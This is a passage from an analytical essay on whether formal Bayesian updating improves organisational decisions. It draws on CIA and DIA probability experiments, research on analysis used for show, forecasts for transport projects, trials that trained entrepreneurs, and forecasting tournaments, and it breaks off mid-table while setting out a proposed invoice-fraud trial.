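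Failed talks could also be evidence of hostility they had not caused. If the talks collapsed because Egypt made unreasonable demands, the experts might reasonably conclude that Egypt was more hostile than they had thought, and raise their probability of war. Someone who considered only the direct effects of failure would leave out this evidence. Respondents read in the instructions that if an outcome they considered very unlikely did occur, their current view was probably wrong and needed revising.

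Allon had good reason to want causal effects when deciding what to concede, because a concession would not make a secretly hostile Egypt friendly. But he needed the indirect effects as well as the direct ones, including how a war would affect Jordan. The experts' answers were therefore inadequate both as forecasts and as advice about concessions.

In formal updating, the mistake affects the likelihood ratio. Suppose an auditor considers whether an office that files its accounts late is more likely to have a fraud. Late filing does not cause fraud, and fraud need not cause late filing, but both are more common in badly run offices:

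| | Share of offices | Have a fraud | File late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly run | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Well run | 90% | 5% | 20% |

If fraud and late filing are otherwise unrelated, 36% of offices with a fraud file late, compared with 23% of offices without one, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.6. An auditor who looks only for a direct causal link will put the ratio at 1 and disregard the evidence. Applying Bayes' rule will then combine the auditor's figures correctly, but it won't reveal that one of them is an estimate of the wrong quantity.

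Zlotnick found a harder case in President Kennedy's public warnings to the Soviet Union in 1962 against putting missiles in Cuba. Applied mechanically, Bayes' rule treats the warnings as evidence for missiles, because Kennedy was more likely to give them if missiles were on the way. But he gave them to deter the Soviet leaders, and if they worked they made missiles less likely. Zlotnick advised analysts to imagine that the odds had been even before the warnings and to judge what they would be afterwards. Since the imagined prior odds are 1, the answer equals the likelihood ratio. He admitted that this went against the spirit of the method, because the analysts were once again judging the hypothesis directly.

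Another option is *cross-impact analysis*, which Heuer describes. Experts estimate how each event would directly affect each of the others, and a computer works out the indirect effects. CIA analysts who tried it on Rhodesia liked it very much, but their approval does not show that its forecasts were accurate. The technique might have revealed the connection from failed talks through war to Jordan, but it would still have depended on the experts' estimates of each link.

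### Percentages at the Defense Intelligence Agency

In a separate American trial, the Defense Intelligence Agency began in January 1976 to put percentages beside judgements in some of its reports, with a letter from A to C for the analyst's confidence in the sources. Analysts could arrive at the percentages however they liked and did not have to use Bayesian calculation. Marchio (2014), in *If the Weatherman Can*, traces the trial to senior defence officials who were tired of phrases such as "it is believed". Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, who became the agency's director in May 1976, thought that if weather forecasters could use numbers, intelligence analysts could do better too.

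The agency then surveyed 750 readers, of whom 128 (17%) replied. Most respondents favoured the percentages, but few were enthusiastic about the letters. In July the agency dropped the letters and extended the percentages to all major judgements in one series of reports. Because so few readers replied, the survey may have overrepresented those who liked the change. It also measured whether readers found the percentages useful but did not test their accuracy. Donald Mathis, an analyst who wrote such reports, told Marchio that the agency had not consistently tracked the accuracy of its judgements and that some analysts had too little training.

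The CIA's exercises lacked a similar check. Fisk compared two methods on one question, and Schweitzer reported that calculation moved opinions faster, but neither had a separate group of analysts working on the same questions without Bayesian methods. Fisk's analysts made their direct estimates while taking part in the Bayesian exercise, so even those estimates may have benefited from the shared list of events. Accounts of this kind can show that professionals were able to produce the inputs and what went wrong when they did, but not how much a method improved accuracy or how often other organisations would meet the same problems.

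Later researchers have used designs better suited to measuring accuracy, such as the tribe problem that Mandel and colleagues gave to trained and untrained analysts. Stastny and Lehner's *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* compared 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports with forecasts of the same events in a prediction market, where participants trade on what will happen. Agencies have been slower to test their methods. Artner, Girven and Bruce's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* found that US intelligence did not systematically evaluate its structured techniques, and suggested controlled experiments under realistic conditions.

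The Defense Intelligence Agency kept using percentages until at least August 1977, and probably for about two more years in some form. Marchio thinks the practice faded largely because its sponsors left. Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Ellsworth, its most important supporter, departed in January 1977, and Wilson retired that August. Few other readers had asked for numbers. None of the 97 producers and users of intelligence interviewed for a CIA study mentioned the experiments with numerical scales as an example to follow. Some analysts also feared that a percentage would make a hunch look more precise than it was. In *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, Dhami (2018) cites a more recent study in which Canadian analysts gave similar reasons for avoiding numbers.

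Bayesian reports remained a very small part of the CIA's political research. Heuer wrote that country analysts usually met his division's proposals with scepticism or hostility, but said afterwards that the work had been worth doing. He thought the true test was whether other analysts changed their own methods, and by that test he judged the division's success "more modest than we might hope". The agency also offered a course that covered Bayesian analysis and other statistics. One CIA graduate told Marchio that he found no support back in his office for applying any of it to his political work.

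## Studies of how organisations use analysis

The CIA graduate who found no support for Bayesian methods in his office worked for an organisation that mostly did not use them. Kay's objection concerns organisations that do pay for analysis. If they use it only to defend decisions they have already made, the fourth step of the argument for formal updating fails.

### The case that analysis is for show

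Franklin's Gambit takes its name from a story Franklin told against himself. He was avoiding meat and fish when he smelled freshly grilled fish, and he reasoned that fish deserve to be eaten because they eat other fish. He remarked that being a reasonable creature is convenient, because one can find a reason for whatever one wants to do. Kay noticed that his own firm did not use the economic models it sold, and concluded that clients wanted the models in order to persuade boards, investors and government agencies. He makes the same complaint about the forms people fill in when they hire staff, map risks or appraise investments. He thinks the forms are at best irrelevant and at worst distort judgement, because people have to justify their decisions in the forms' terms.

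Martha Feldman and James March tried to explain in 1981 why organisations gather much more information than they use. According to a summary on the blog Eight to Late (2012), they argued that people take the volume of information as a sign of competence, so a manager can gain from collecting it and then ignoring it. They also argued that managers get into trouble for skipping a report that would have revealed a problem, but are rarely blamed for commissioning useless ones, especially if another department pays for them. And because the people who supply information often care about the decision, a sensible manager will discount much of what they supply.

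The Swedish organisation theorist Nils Brunsson argued in *The Irrationality of Action and Action Rationality* (1982) that rational decision-making is a bad basis for action, because comparing several options and listing the drawbacks of each creates doubt. People commit more readily to a plan if they have considered few alternatives and heard mostly good things about it.

In *Organizing for Inconsistencies*, Brunsson (1986) adds that thorough analysis suits organisations that must please groups with incompatible demands, because they can discuss every demand without meeting it. He describes a Swedish city that could afford only one large investment. Before an election, its leading politicians ranked 44 projects and put a new school first. A few weeks after the election, they ranked the school second to last. The budget a month later left out the school and included four other projects. The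 city carried out one of them, a new Town Hall.

Starbuck (1983), in *Organizations as Action Generators*, holds that organisations mostly act from routine and then look for problems that their actions might solve. A factory, for example, makes goods because its staff and machines are there to make them, not because somebody first analysed a problem. Starbuck thinks only a very small percentage of activity starts from a problem. He draws on case studies and transcripts of people solving problems, but does not count how often each pattern occurs across organisations.

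If all this is right, an organisation that adopts Bayes' rule will get a more impressive way to defend its decisions. But the sceptics make three claims that need different evidence: that analysis comes after the decision, that it does not affect the decision, and that it makes the decision worse. For example, a report written after the decision to defend a merger may still contain a figure that leads the board to reject the merger.

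### Analysis written to persuade

In 1989 Ann Langley published *In Search of Rationality*, a study of formal analysis in three organisations. She found that analysis served four groups of purposes: information, communication, direction and control, and symbolism. A manager might commission a study to learn something, to convince a colleague, to make subordinates work on a problem, or to look rational. The dominant purpose depended partly on whether the person who wanted the analysis ranked above or below its intended readers.

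Kay's clients fit this picture. They had made up their minds, but they still needed boards, investors or agencies to agree. Otherwise, nobody would have paid for a model. Langley, Mintzberg and colleagues (1995) question the usual assumption that an organisation's decisions are identifiable events. If a choice takes shape over months of meetings, there may be no moment when analysis stops informing the decision and starts justifying one already made.

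Langley's data also go against the idea that analysis and politics are alternatives. In *Formal analysis and strategic decision making*, Langley (1991) suggests that the more people need to persuade and bargain with one another, the more formal analysis they may need. Someone who could decide and act alone would have nobody to write a report for. In *Between “Paralysis by Analysis” and “Extinction by Instinct”*, a later article for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review, she says that conflict and uncertainty lead people to produce more analysis, though it sometimes has little effect on the decision. Three organisations are too few to show how common this is, but they are enough to show that analysis can serve a symbolic purpose alongside others.

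Peter Tingling and Michael Brydon call the practice of fitting evidence to a decision "decision-based evidence making". They distinguish evidence that makes a decision, evidence that informs it and evidence that merely supports it in *Is Decision-Based Evidence Making Necessarily Bad?*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review. They studied a large North American financial institution that was considering a new e-mail system. The institution had already reviewed the main suppliers' systems twice, and both reviews had recommended staying with the existing one. The question came up again because the head of a small but profitable division wanted a system that worked better with a tool that only his division used.

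Two reviews had therefore failed to settle the matter, which supports the sceptics. But both had recorded a recommendation that an influential manager disliked. Tingling and Brydon warn that subordinates shape evidence to fit what they think their leaders expect, so senior managers may believe that they are following the evidence when it was shaped to suit them.

### How to tilt a Bayesian calculation

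Formal updating offers plenty of room for such shaping. Suppose a firm suspects a supplier of overcharging. The prior is 10%, there are five independent warning signs, and the firm will investigate if the probability is above 30%. The purchasing manager, who wants to keep the supplier, gives each sign a likelihood ratio of 1.2:

(1 to 9) × 1.2⁵ ≈ 0.28 to 1, or 22%

The head of audit, who wants an investigation, gives each sign a ratio of 1.6:

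(1 to 9) × 1.6⁵ ≈ 1.17 to 1, or 54%

If 48% of dishonest suppliers show a given sign, the likelihood ratio is 1.2 when 40% of honest suppliers also show it and 1.6 when 30% do. Both ratios look reasonable, and few people could say from memory which is right. Even a sample of 90 honest suppliers would leave a margin of error of about ten percentage points on the share who show the sign.

Adjusting the ratios is only one of the ways to move the result:

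| What the analyst does | Probability of overcharging |
|---|---|
| Uses a ratio of 1.2 for each of the five signs | 22% |
| Uses 1.2 but counts each sign twice under different names | 41% |
| Uses 1.6 for each sign | 54% |
| Uses 1.2 but raises the prior from 10% to 32% | 54% |
| Uses 1.6 and includes two signs of honesty, each with a ratio of 1/1.6 | 31% |

An analyst who wanted to reach 54% by changing only the prior would have to more than triple it, and a colleague would probably ask why. Five small adjustments to the ratios have the same effect and are harder to spot. The last row shows that an analyst can also go from 31% to 54% by leaving out two facts in the supplier's favour, even if they judge the remaining facts correctly.

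Some CIA analysts adjusted their inputs in this way when they disliked how their calculated probabilities were changing. But unaided judgement is even easier to skew. For example, a purchasing manager who says "I've worked with them for years" gives no ratio that the head of audit could dispute.

The calculation loses this advantage if the board sees only the final figure. The board may take "22%" more seriously than the manager's word, although the figure rests on little else. The board would do better to see the whole range from 22% to 54%, which includes the 30% threshold.

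### Forecasts for railways and roads

Large construction projects provide the best records of what happens when people who want a project also supply its numbers. Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021), in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, compared forecasts with results for public investments such as dams, bridges and railways. According to Saïd Business School in Oxford, where Flyvbjerg worked, the sample covered 2,062 projects in 104 countries between 1927 and 2018. Reason Foundation's *Examining the causes of cost overruns on rail and road projects* gives the averages for transport, with the number of projects in brackets:

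| Type of project | Actual cost divided by forecast | Actual benefits divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Bus rapid transit | 1.41 (6) | 0.42 (4) |
| Rail | 1.40 (265) | 0.66 (74) |
| Tunnels | 1.36 (48) | 0.81 (23) |
| Bridges | 1.32 (49) | 0.96 (26) |
| Roads | 1.24 (869) | 0.96 (532) |

For every type of project, the average error made the project look better than it turned out to be, whereas honest random errors should fall on both sides of the truth. The average railway delivered 66% of its forecast benefits and cost 140% of its forecast. A railway forecast to return $1.50 of benefits per dollar of cost would therefore return about 71 cents if it performed like the average one (1.50 × 0.66/1.40).

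The pattern does not prove that planners lied, because they may have been sincerely optimistic. Choosing the project with the lowest estimate can also produce overruns, even when the estimates are unbiased. Suppose that two possible railways would each cost $100 million, and that each estimate is independently equally likely to be $80 million or $120 million. The estimates are right on average, but the lower one will be $80 million three times out of four. A ministry that always builds the line with the lower estimate will therefore have an average estimate of $90 million and overspend by 11% overall. Some of the recorded overruns may have arisen this way, but nobody can tell how many by looking only at approved projects.

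ENR's news report on the study, *Study: Cost-Benefit Analyses for Projects Are 'Worse than Worthless'*, says that the forecasts typically overstated the ratio of benefits to costs by 50% to 200%. The data do not support the headline's claim, which would require a comparison with projects that governments chose without any analysis. The benefit figures mostly reflect how many people used a project in its first year, and the cost figures cover only construction, so they measure forecasting errors and cannot establish whether a project was worth building. With average errors, a railway that was forecast to return $3 for each dollar would still have returned about $1.41.

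ENR's list of proposed remedies includes using the actual results of earlier projects to correct forecasts, rewarding accurate forecasters and punishing inaccurate ones, and independent audits. The first uses a base rate to protect forecasts from politics. A finance ministry that knows railways have cost 40% more than forecast can add 40% to a new estimate without working out whether the planners were optimistic or dishonest. Planners who expect this may submit even lower estimates, so the ministry would need to keep its records up to date.

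### Accurate forecasts that few people used

An organisation can also obtain accurate probabilities and make little use of them. In 2010 the US intelligence agencies opened a prediction market on their classified network, where staff traded points instead of money. It collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, and these were more accurate than the predictions in traditional intelligence reports. Yet one official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports cited the market before its funding ended in 2020.

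Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, interviewed 25 national security professionals to find out why. All of them knew of the market or of a related forecasting programme. The researchers sorted the answers under five headings that they had chosen in advance:

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|
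| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | Analysts had no career reason to use the forecasts, and no office was responsible for them |
| Lack of interest | 56% | Decision-makers did not see how to act on a probability |
| Doubts about accuracy | 48% | Few people knew the market's record |
| Difficulty of use | 8% | Busy analysts had no time to try it |
| Lack of transparency | 8% | People distrusted an unfamiliar method |

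The percentages are less exact than they look. The interviewers' key question was how to make new forecasting projects permanent, so the answers are as much suggestions for the future as explanations of the past. The three researchers also counted an answer under a heading if any one of them thought it belonged there.

Even so, the answers differ from Kay's account. His clients valued analysis because it supported what they wanted, whereas many of these officials ignored forecasts that did not threaten any particular decision. One former analyst said, "I truly did not know it was valuable at all", and had assumed that the people running the market were bored. Publicising the market's record might have corrected that impression, but it would have done little to persuade an official who said that most important choices do not depend on whether a probability is 20% or 40%.

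That official is right unless the threshold for acting lies between the two figures. A forecast is therefore easier to act on when it comes with a threshold. The report that left Israel's director-general unmoved did not include one.

Interviewees often recommended finding a senior "champion" who would ask to see the forecasts. The Defense Intelligence Agency's use of percentages depended on such sponsors in the 1970s and faded after they left. A rule would last longer than a sponsor, and 60% of interviewees favoured requiring analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Others feared that analysts would merely tick a box, which is also Kay's complaint about forms. Outside government, the Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* urges the intelligence agencies to adopt crowd forecasting.

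### When one-sided analysis still tells the board something

Suppose a manager wants to launch a product and commissions a study to win over the board. The board gives the launch a 40% chance of success and will approve anything above 30%. The analysts know what the manager hopes to hear. They will write a favourable report 90% of the time if the product would succeed, and 60% of the time if it would fail.

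| Report | Likelihood ratio for success | Board's new probability |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 | 50% |
| Unfavourable | 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 | 14% |

A favourable report changes little, because the board already thought one likely, but an unfavourable report is strong evidence against the launch, because the analysts had good reason to avoid writing it. With these figures, the report will be unfavourable 28% of the time, and the board will then reject a launch it would otherwise have approved. The analysis therefore affects the organisation's decision even though the manager had already made theirs.

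If the analysts would write a favourable report whatever they found, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the report should not change the board's view of the proposal. A board that suspects Franklin's Gambit can therefore ask how often the firm's past studies have opposed the people who commissioned them. A firm whose last 50 investment appraisals all recommended investing has a problem, but its analysts may not have been biased. Managers may have dropped their weakest ideas as soon as they saw the first figures, in which case the appraisals influenced decisions before the board read them.

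Analysis written purely for show can also have effects. In *What Lies Behind Organizational Facades and How Organizational Facades Lie*, Abrahamson and Beaumard (2008) describe a French group's research laboratory in the United States, which they call Sogenious Labs. After the group's shares lost more than 40% of their value, headquarters told the laboratory to align its work with the group's strategy. The engineers spent two weeks making slides. They reused old material, presented unfinished projects as complete and searched the company's website for the right jargon. Their plan divided the laboratory into five new departments, one for each of the group's markets.

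The visiting executives were delighted and held the laboratory up as a model. Its staff went back to their old projects, and eventually only the chief executive and the man who had built its new internal website still read it. But the head of the group's Chinese subsidiary flew over, took the slides home and put the plan into practice. According to Abrahamson and Beaumard, it succeeded there because the young subsidiary had no old projects and budgets to protect. Headquarters then pressed the plan on other subsidiaries, some of which put up façades of their own. The account covers a single anonymised company and doesn't measure the Chinese success, but it does show that a document can matter to readers its writers never had in mind.

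A written forecast can also constrain the people who produced it. One of the officials whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed thought that middle managers feared numerical forecasts because they would "create a system of accountability". The managers would have had little to fear if the numbers had no effect. However, the Swedish city's list of 44 projects constrained nobody, even though the politicians had put the school at the top in writing. A written record constrains people only if somebody who can object compares it with what happens next.

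### Analysis, politics and success

The claim that analysis makes decisions worse is the hardest of the three to test, because testing it requires knowing how the decisions turned out. Dean and Sharfman (1996), in *Does Decision-Process Matter*, followed 52 strategic decisions in 24 companies. They measured *procedural rationality* (how far managers gathered relevant information and relied on analysing it) and political behaviour, such as bargaining, using power and hiding one's aims. After allowing for how favourable the business environment was and how well the company carried out the decision, they found that decisions with more procedural rationality were more successful and those with more political behaviour were less successful.

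The same researchers had already asked whether a company has to choose between analysis and politics. In *The Relationship Between Procedural Rationality and Political-Behavior in Strategic Decision-Making*, Dean and Sharfman (1993) used structured interviews with several people about each of 61 decisions, again in 24 companies. They found that knowing managers had fought over a decision did not help to predict whether they had also analysed it.

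This seems to contradict Langley's view that conflict produces analysis, but the two studies measured different things. Langley looked at the analysis people produced, some of which had little effect, while the other study measured procedural rationality, which includes relying on the analysis to make the choice. Conflict could lead a company to produce more reports without making anyone more likely to follow them. An organisation that wants to know whether it uses analysis should therefore count the decisions that changed because of its reports, rather than the reports themselves.

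Other studies have had similar results. Walter, Kellermanns and Lechner (2012) studied 103 alliances between high-technology firms and found that procedural rationality mattered. Shepherd, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2019), in *Political Behavior Does Not (always) Undermine Strategic Decision-Making*, examined 117 strategic decisions and found that politics did less damage in top teams that shared power and worked closely together. They explain that politics harms decisions partly by leading people to withhold or distort information. This would harm a Bayesian calculation as much as any other method, since the head of audit cannot rate a warning sign that the purchasing manager has withheld.

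In *Surprising but true*, Nutt (1999) studied 356 decisions in medium to large organisations in the United States and Canada and judged that half failed. He traced the failures to managers who imposed a solution, limited the search for alternatives and used power to carry out their plans. Managers did better when they set objectives, searched freely and involved the important people. These findings are hard to reconcile with Brunsson's recommendation to consider few alternatives as a way to get things done.

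Starbuck describes Facit, a Swedish maker of office machines that had the unity and enthusiasm Brunsson thinks action requires. Its managers agreed that mechanical calculators were the heart of the business, and between 1962 and 1970 its sales and profits more than doubled. When electronic calculators appeared, the company relied on information from its own customers, who liked mechanical ones, and concluded that the market would change slowly. It had no way to learn from people who were buying electronic calculators. Demand for mechanical calculators collapsed, and the managers closed factories that made typewriters and office furniture in order to protect the ones that made calculators. After the board sold the company, the new managers found that customers wanted at least three times as many typewriters as it could make.

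Better arithmetic would not have saved Facit, because an analyst calculating how quickly customers would switch would have used the company's own records and so started from the wrong reference class. Nobody at Facit had a reason to collect different data, because a one-sided process does not give anyone such a reason.

Brunsson is still right that doubt has a downside. Suppose a product has a 40% chance of success if the staff believe in it and a 25% chance if they don't, and that launching is worthwhile above 30%. A long public debate about the odds could weaken the staff's belief enough to make a good launch a bad one. The assumptions of Good's theorem exclude such cases. But the board can calculate the chance of success with a committed staff, decide, and then stop debating so that the staff stay committed.

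Another drawback of analysis is delay. Langley's article for managers opens with a joke by the businessman Ross Perot that people at General Motors who saw a snake would hire a consultant on snakes and then form a committee. When a decision is easy to reverse, a firm may learn more from acting and watching the result than from another month of estimates.

The studies of strategic decisions leave doubts about formal updating. Companies chose how much to analyse, so those that gathered more information may also have had abler managers or easier problems, and the statistical controls may not have removed these differences. Researchers also still disagree about how to interpret the combined evidence, and *Decision comprehensiveness and the outcomes of firms* (Miller and McKee, 2021) disputes some conclusions of a recent meta-analysis. Finally, procedural rationality covers any serious use of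 information, from a table of past sales to a cost-benefit analysis. A company could score highly without writing down a prior, so its success would not show whether a calculated posterior would have served it better than a careful discussion of the same facts.

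## Randomised trials and forecasting tournaments

In a randomised trial, people are assigned at random to learn a method, so capable managers are no more likely than others to learn it. In the largest trials with founders and forecasters, participants learned to reason explicitly from evidence, which is broader than calculating with Bayes' rule.

### Teaching founders to test their ideas

*A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combined four trials covering 759 firms. Most of the firms were new, though the London trial also admitted established small businesses. Each trial randomly assigned about half of its firms to a treatment group and the rest to a control group.

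Both groups had the same instructors and number of sessions, and both learned to describe their business on a one-page chart and to collect evidence through interviews, surveys and experiments. Control founders could use these tools however they liked. Treated founders had to state a theory of why their business would create value, derive hypotheses from it, test them and revise their beliefs. One treated founder, who sold consumer electronics, believed that customers know little about technology and only want their particular problem solved. To test this, he advertised some memory cards as solutions for specific devices and others as ordinary products, and the first kind sold much better.

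His test was useful because that result was more probable if his theory was right than if it was wrong. But the course did not have him write down those two probabilities or calculate a posterior. Camuffo and colleagues model founders' beliefs as subjective probabilities that founders revise by Bayesian updating, but they taught founders to form theories and test them.

To measure whether founders adopted the method, research assistants phoned them about every four weeks, for up to 16 months (nine in London). They asked open questions about recent decisions and used 16 items to score the answers from 0 to 5. The average score was 2.23. Training raised it modestly, by 0.32, or about a quarter of the standard deviation among founders.

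These are the estimated differences between treated and control firms. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the training had no effect:

| Trial | Firms | Extra share that dropped their idea (percentage points) | Extra revenue per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2016 | 116 | 3.5 (p = .647) | EUR 10,799 (p = .125) |
| Milan, 2017 | 250 | 9.6 (p = .044) | EUR 1,517 (p = .136) |
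| Turin, 2018 | 132 | 15.8 (p = .084) | EUR 3,254 (p = .027) |
| London, 2019 | 261 | 9.7 (p = .035) | EUR 12,228 (p = .164) |
| All four | 759 | 9.8 (p = .001) | EUR 6,999 (p = .030) |

Every estimate is positive, but most are too imprecise to be convincing alone. Treated firms also dropped their ideas about 2.7 weeks earlier on average. That average includes the two-thirds of the 759 firms that never dropped their idea, so the difference arises partly because more treated firms dropped theirs.

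### How much the revenue figure can bear

Many firms earned nothing during the trials, and a few earned a great deal. The average revenue was about EUR 15,750, the standard deviation was EUR 83,000, and the most successful firm earned EUR 1.49 million. That firm's revenue alone adds about EUR 3,900 to the average for its group of roughly 380 firms, which is more than half of the difference between the groups.

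The p-value of .030 comes from a method that allows for similarities among firms with the same instructor. If we instead treat the firms as independent, the EUR 7,000 difference has a standard error of about EUR 6,000, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The same check hardly weakens the result for dropped ideas, which would still arise by chance less than 1% of the time. So the trials provide good evidence that the training changed what founders did, but much weaker evidence that it made them richer.

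### Was dropping the idea a good decision?

Dropping an idea is right only if the founder had something better to do, and nobody can observe how a dropped idea would have turned out. Suppose that 20 out of 100 founders have an idea that would succeed, and that training leads ten more of the 100 to drop their ideas. If all ten ideas were bad, the training helped. But the trial would record the same ten-point increase in the share of founders who dropped their ideas if they dropped good and bad ones alike, in which case about two of the ten would have succeeded.

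Camuffo and colleagues' explanation adds to this doubt. In their model, a founder commits to an idea if its probability of success exceeds a threshold. They suggest that training helps founders find promising ideas sooner, which should make them drop fewer ideas, but also makes them more sceptical, which raises the threshold. Trained founders dropped more ideas, so Camuffo and colleagues infer that the second effect was stronger. But a founder who raises the threshold from 30% to 50% will drop an idea with a 40% chance of success without estimating that chance any more accurately.

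The researchers have also counted opposite results as successes. An early account of the first trial, SDA Bocconi's *a scientific approach to decision making in business*, reported as a benefit that treated founders were less likely to give up in the initial stages. The first trial also found that training led to more major changes to a firm's product or customers, while *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, an earlier version of the four-trial study, reported fewer. The published version found no clear effect on the total number of changes, but treated firms were more likely to make exactly one and less likely to make more than two. That pattern may well be right, but the explanation came after the results and needs a fresh test. Following founders for longer would also help. In *Scientific decision-making, project selection and longer-term outcomes*, Coali, Gambardella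 and Novelli study 382 entrepreneurs from two trials with that aim.

### Other trials with entrepreneurs

A course can improve a business without improving anyone's use of evidence. Campos, Frese and colleagues (2017), in *Teaching personal initiative beats traditional training in boosting small business*, randomly assigned owners of very small firms in Togo to different courses or to none. A course in being proactive helped their businesses more than a leading course in finance and marketing. Camuffo and colleagues gave their control group a course as well, so a difference between their groups can't be explained by only one group having taken a course. But the instructors knew which founders were in the treated group, and having to produce a theory and a test may have made those founders work harder as well as think better.

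In *Does a Theory-of-Value Add Value?*, Agarwal, Bacco and colleagues (2025) come closer to isolating what helps. They trained one group of Tanzanian agribusiness entrepreneurs to base decisions on evidence, and another to develop a theory before collecting evidence. The second group's businesses performed better afterwards. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that having a theory helped these entrepreneurs coordinate changes across several parts of the business. If so, the benefit came from understanding the hypotheses, which comes before any calculation.

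The method may not help every firm equally. *When do Entrepreneurs Benefit from Acting Like Scientists?*, an analysis of 261 entrepreneurs in a British trial, found that the method's effect on performance depended on how settled the firm's strategy was. Founders with a settled strategy fine-tuned it, while the others reconsidered the core of theirs.

Independent replications would be valuable, because Camuffo and Gambardella also worked on the Tanzanian trial. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one successful replication of the 2020 paper on the first trial, under *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, but this is the 2024 study, which shares three authors with the 2020 paper and includes the original data.

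### An hour of probability training

Revenue depends on many things besides good judgement, but forecasting tournaments measure accuracy directly. From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence community ran a tournament in which volunteers forecast events such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date. One of the five university-based teams, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned some of its forecasters to a short online course.

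The course took 45 minutes in the first year and never more than an hour. It taught people to start from a reference class and its base rate, average several estimates, use statistical models where they exist and watch for common biases. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, illustrate the use of base rates with the 2003 claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. By their count, about 13% of all countries and 17% of Middle Eastern countries had such weapons. They found no record that analysts had considered any such base rate.

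A forecaster who followed the course would look up the 13% and then judge how far to move from it. Formal updating would also require them to quantify how much each piece of evidence should change the estimate. To get from 13% to 90%, for example, they would need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 60, and they would have to explain where that ratio came from.

Chang and colleagues report the average accuracy of forecasters who worked alone. These are Brier scores summed over all possible outcomes, so they run from 0 (perfect) to 2, and someone who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions gets 0.5:

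| Year | No training | Probability training | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

The effect is small but consistent, and worth the hour it takes. Someone who gave the correct answer a probability of 54% on every question would score 0.42, and raising that to 56% would lower the score to about 0.38.

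The evidence is less clear on which part of the course worked. In the first year, some forecasters were instead taught to imagine best and worst cases and question their assumptions, much as intelligence analysts already did. This scenario training improved their scores by 11%, as much as probability training did. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, used a larger sample that included people working in teams, and found that probability training was better than scenario training (p = .026). Their result deserves more weight, because Chang and colleagues left out anyone who had forecast on 30 questions or fewer. Forecasters chose how many questions to forecast on after they were trained, so the groups that remained may no longer have been strictly comparable.

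Mellers and colleagues also randomly assigned some people to work in teams. Midway through the second year's questions, untrained people working alone scored 0.39 and trained ones 0.36, while untrained teams scored 0.32 and trained teams 0.28. An organisation might therefore improve its forecasts more by having people share information than by giving them an hour's course, though it can easily do both.

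Even a good method can do badly on a single question. In 2011, forecasters were asked whether anyone would die in a clash in the South or East China Sea by the end of December. The best forecasters started near the base rate of 20% and lowered their estimates as the months passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

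### Small, frequent revisions

In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick the principles they had used to reach a forecast. Forecasts based on comparison classes were more accurate than the rest, while forecasts marked "adjust and update" were no more accurate than others. Nobody assigned the principles at random, so these results may not show that base rates help or that updating doesn't. Forecasters may have ticked "adjust and update" mainly on difficult questions, or when their first forecast had gone wrong.

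Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, examined what 515 forecasters actually did. They measured how often and how far each person revised forecasts on half of the questions, and compared this with the same person's accuracy on the other half. Average scores, where lower is better, were:

| | Infrequent revisions | Frequent revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Large revisions | 0.432 | 0.374 |
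| Small revisions | 0.394 | 0.292 |

This is a correlation. People who made small revisions were already more accurate in their first forecasts, so they had less to correct. People who revised frequently were at first no more accurate than others, but they improved more as they followed the news.

Randomly assigned training made forecasters' revisions 12% smaller on average. The course did not tell people to make small revisions, and Atanasov and colleagues warn against giving that advice. When they recalculated everyone's final forecasts as if all revisions had been smaller, accuracy fell by up to 4%. Making the revisions 20 to 30% larger would have improved accuracy by only 0.3%.

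They also applied a test that follows from Bayes' rule. If people start at a probability p and update correctly until they learn the answer, the squares of their revisions should add up to p(1 − p) on average. For a starting forecast of 20%, that is 0.16. Someone who goes from 20% to 60%, back to 20% and then to zero has a total of 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.36. An average that high over many questions would show too much movement, though a single case would not. The forecasters as a group moved too much, and only those who made small revisions moved about the right amount. Both results can be true if people react too weakly to real news but also react to noise. An organisation that records its forecasts could run this test on its own staff without asking anyone for a likelihood ratio.

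### A trial of formal updating itself

The tournaments indirectly support the second step of the argument for formal updating, that calculation produces fewer errors than unaided judgement. People forecast better after learning about base rates and other principles, but they still judged the final probability themselves. The founders' trials bear on the fourth step, that the result can change a decision, because they show that reasoning more explicitly can change what a business does. But a founder who doubts an idea can drop it, whereas an analyst in a large company has to convince other people. Even accurate forecasts had little influence on US intelligence reports.

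A trial of both steps could use the offices of a large company that checks invoices for fraud. Chance would assign each office to one of four procedures:

| Group | What staff do with a suspicious invoice |
|---|---|
| A | Judge the probability of fraud as they do now |
| B | List the evidence, judge a likelihood ratio for each item, then judge the probability |
| C | Do the same, but a computer calculates the probability |
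| D | List the evidence, and a computer counts the warning signs and looks up how often past invoices with that count were fraudulent |

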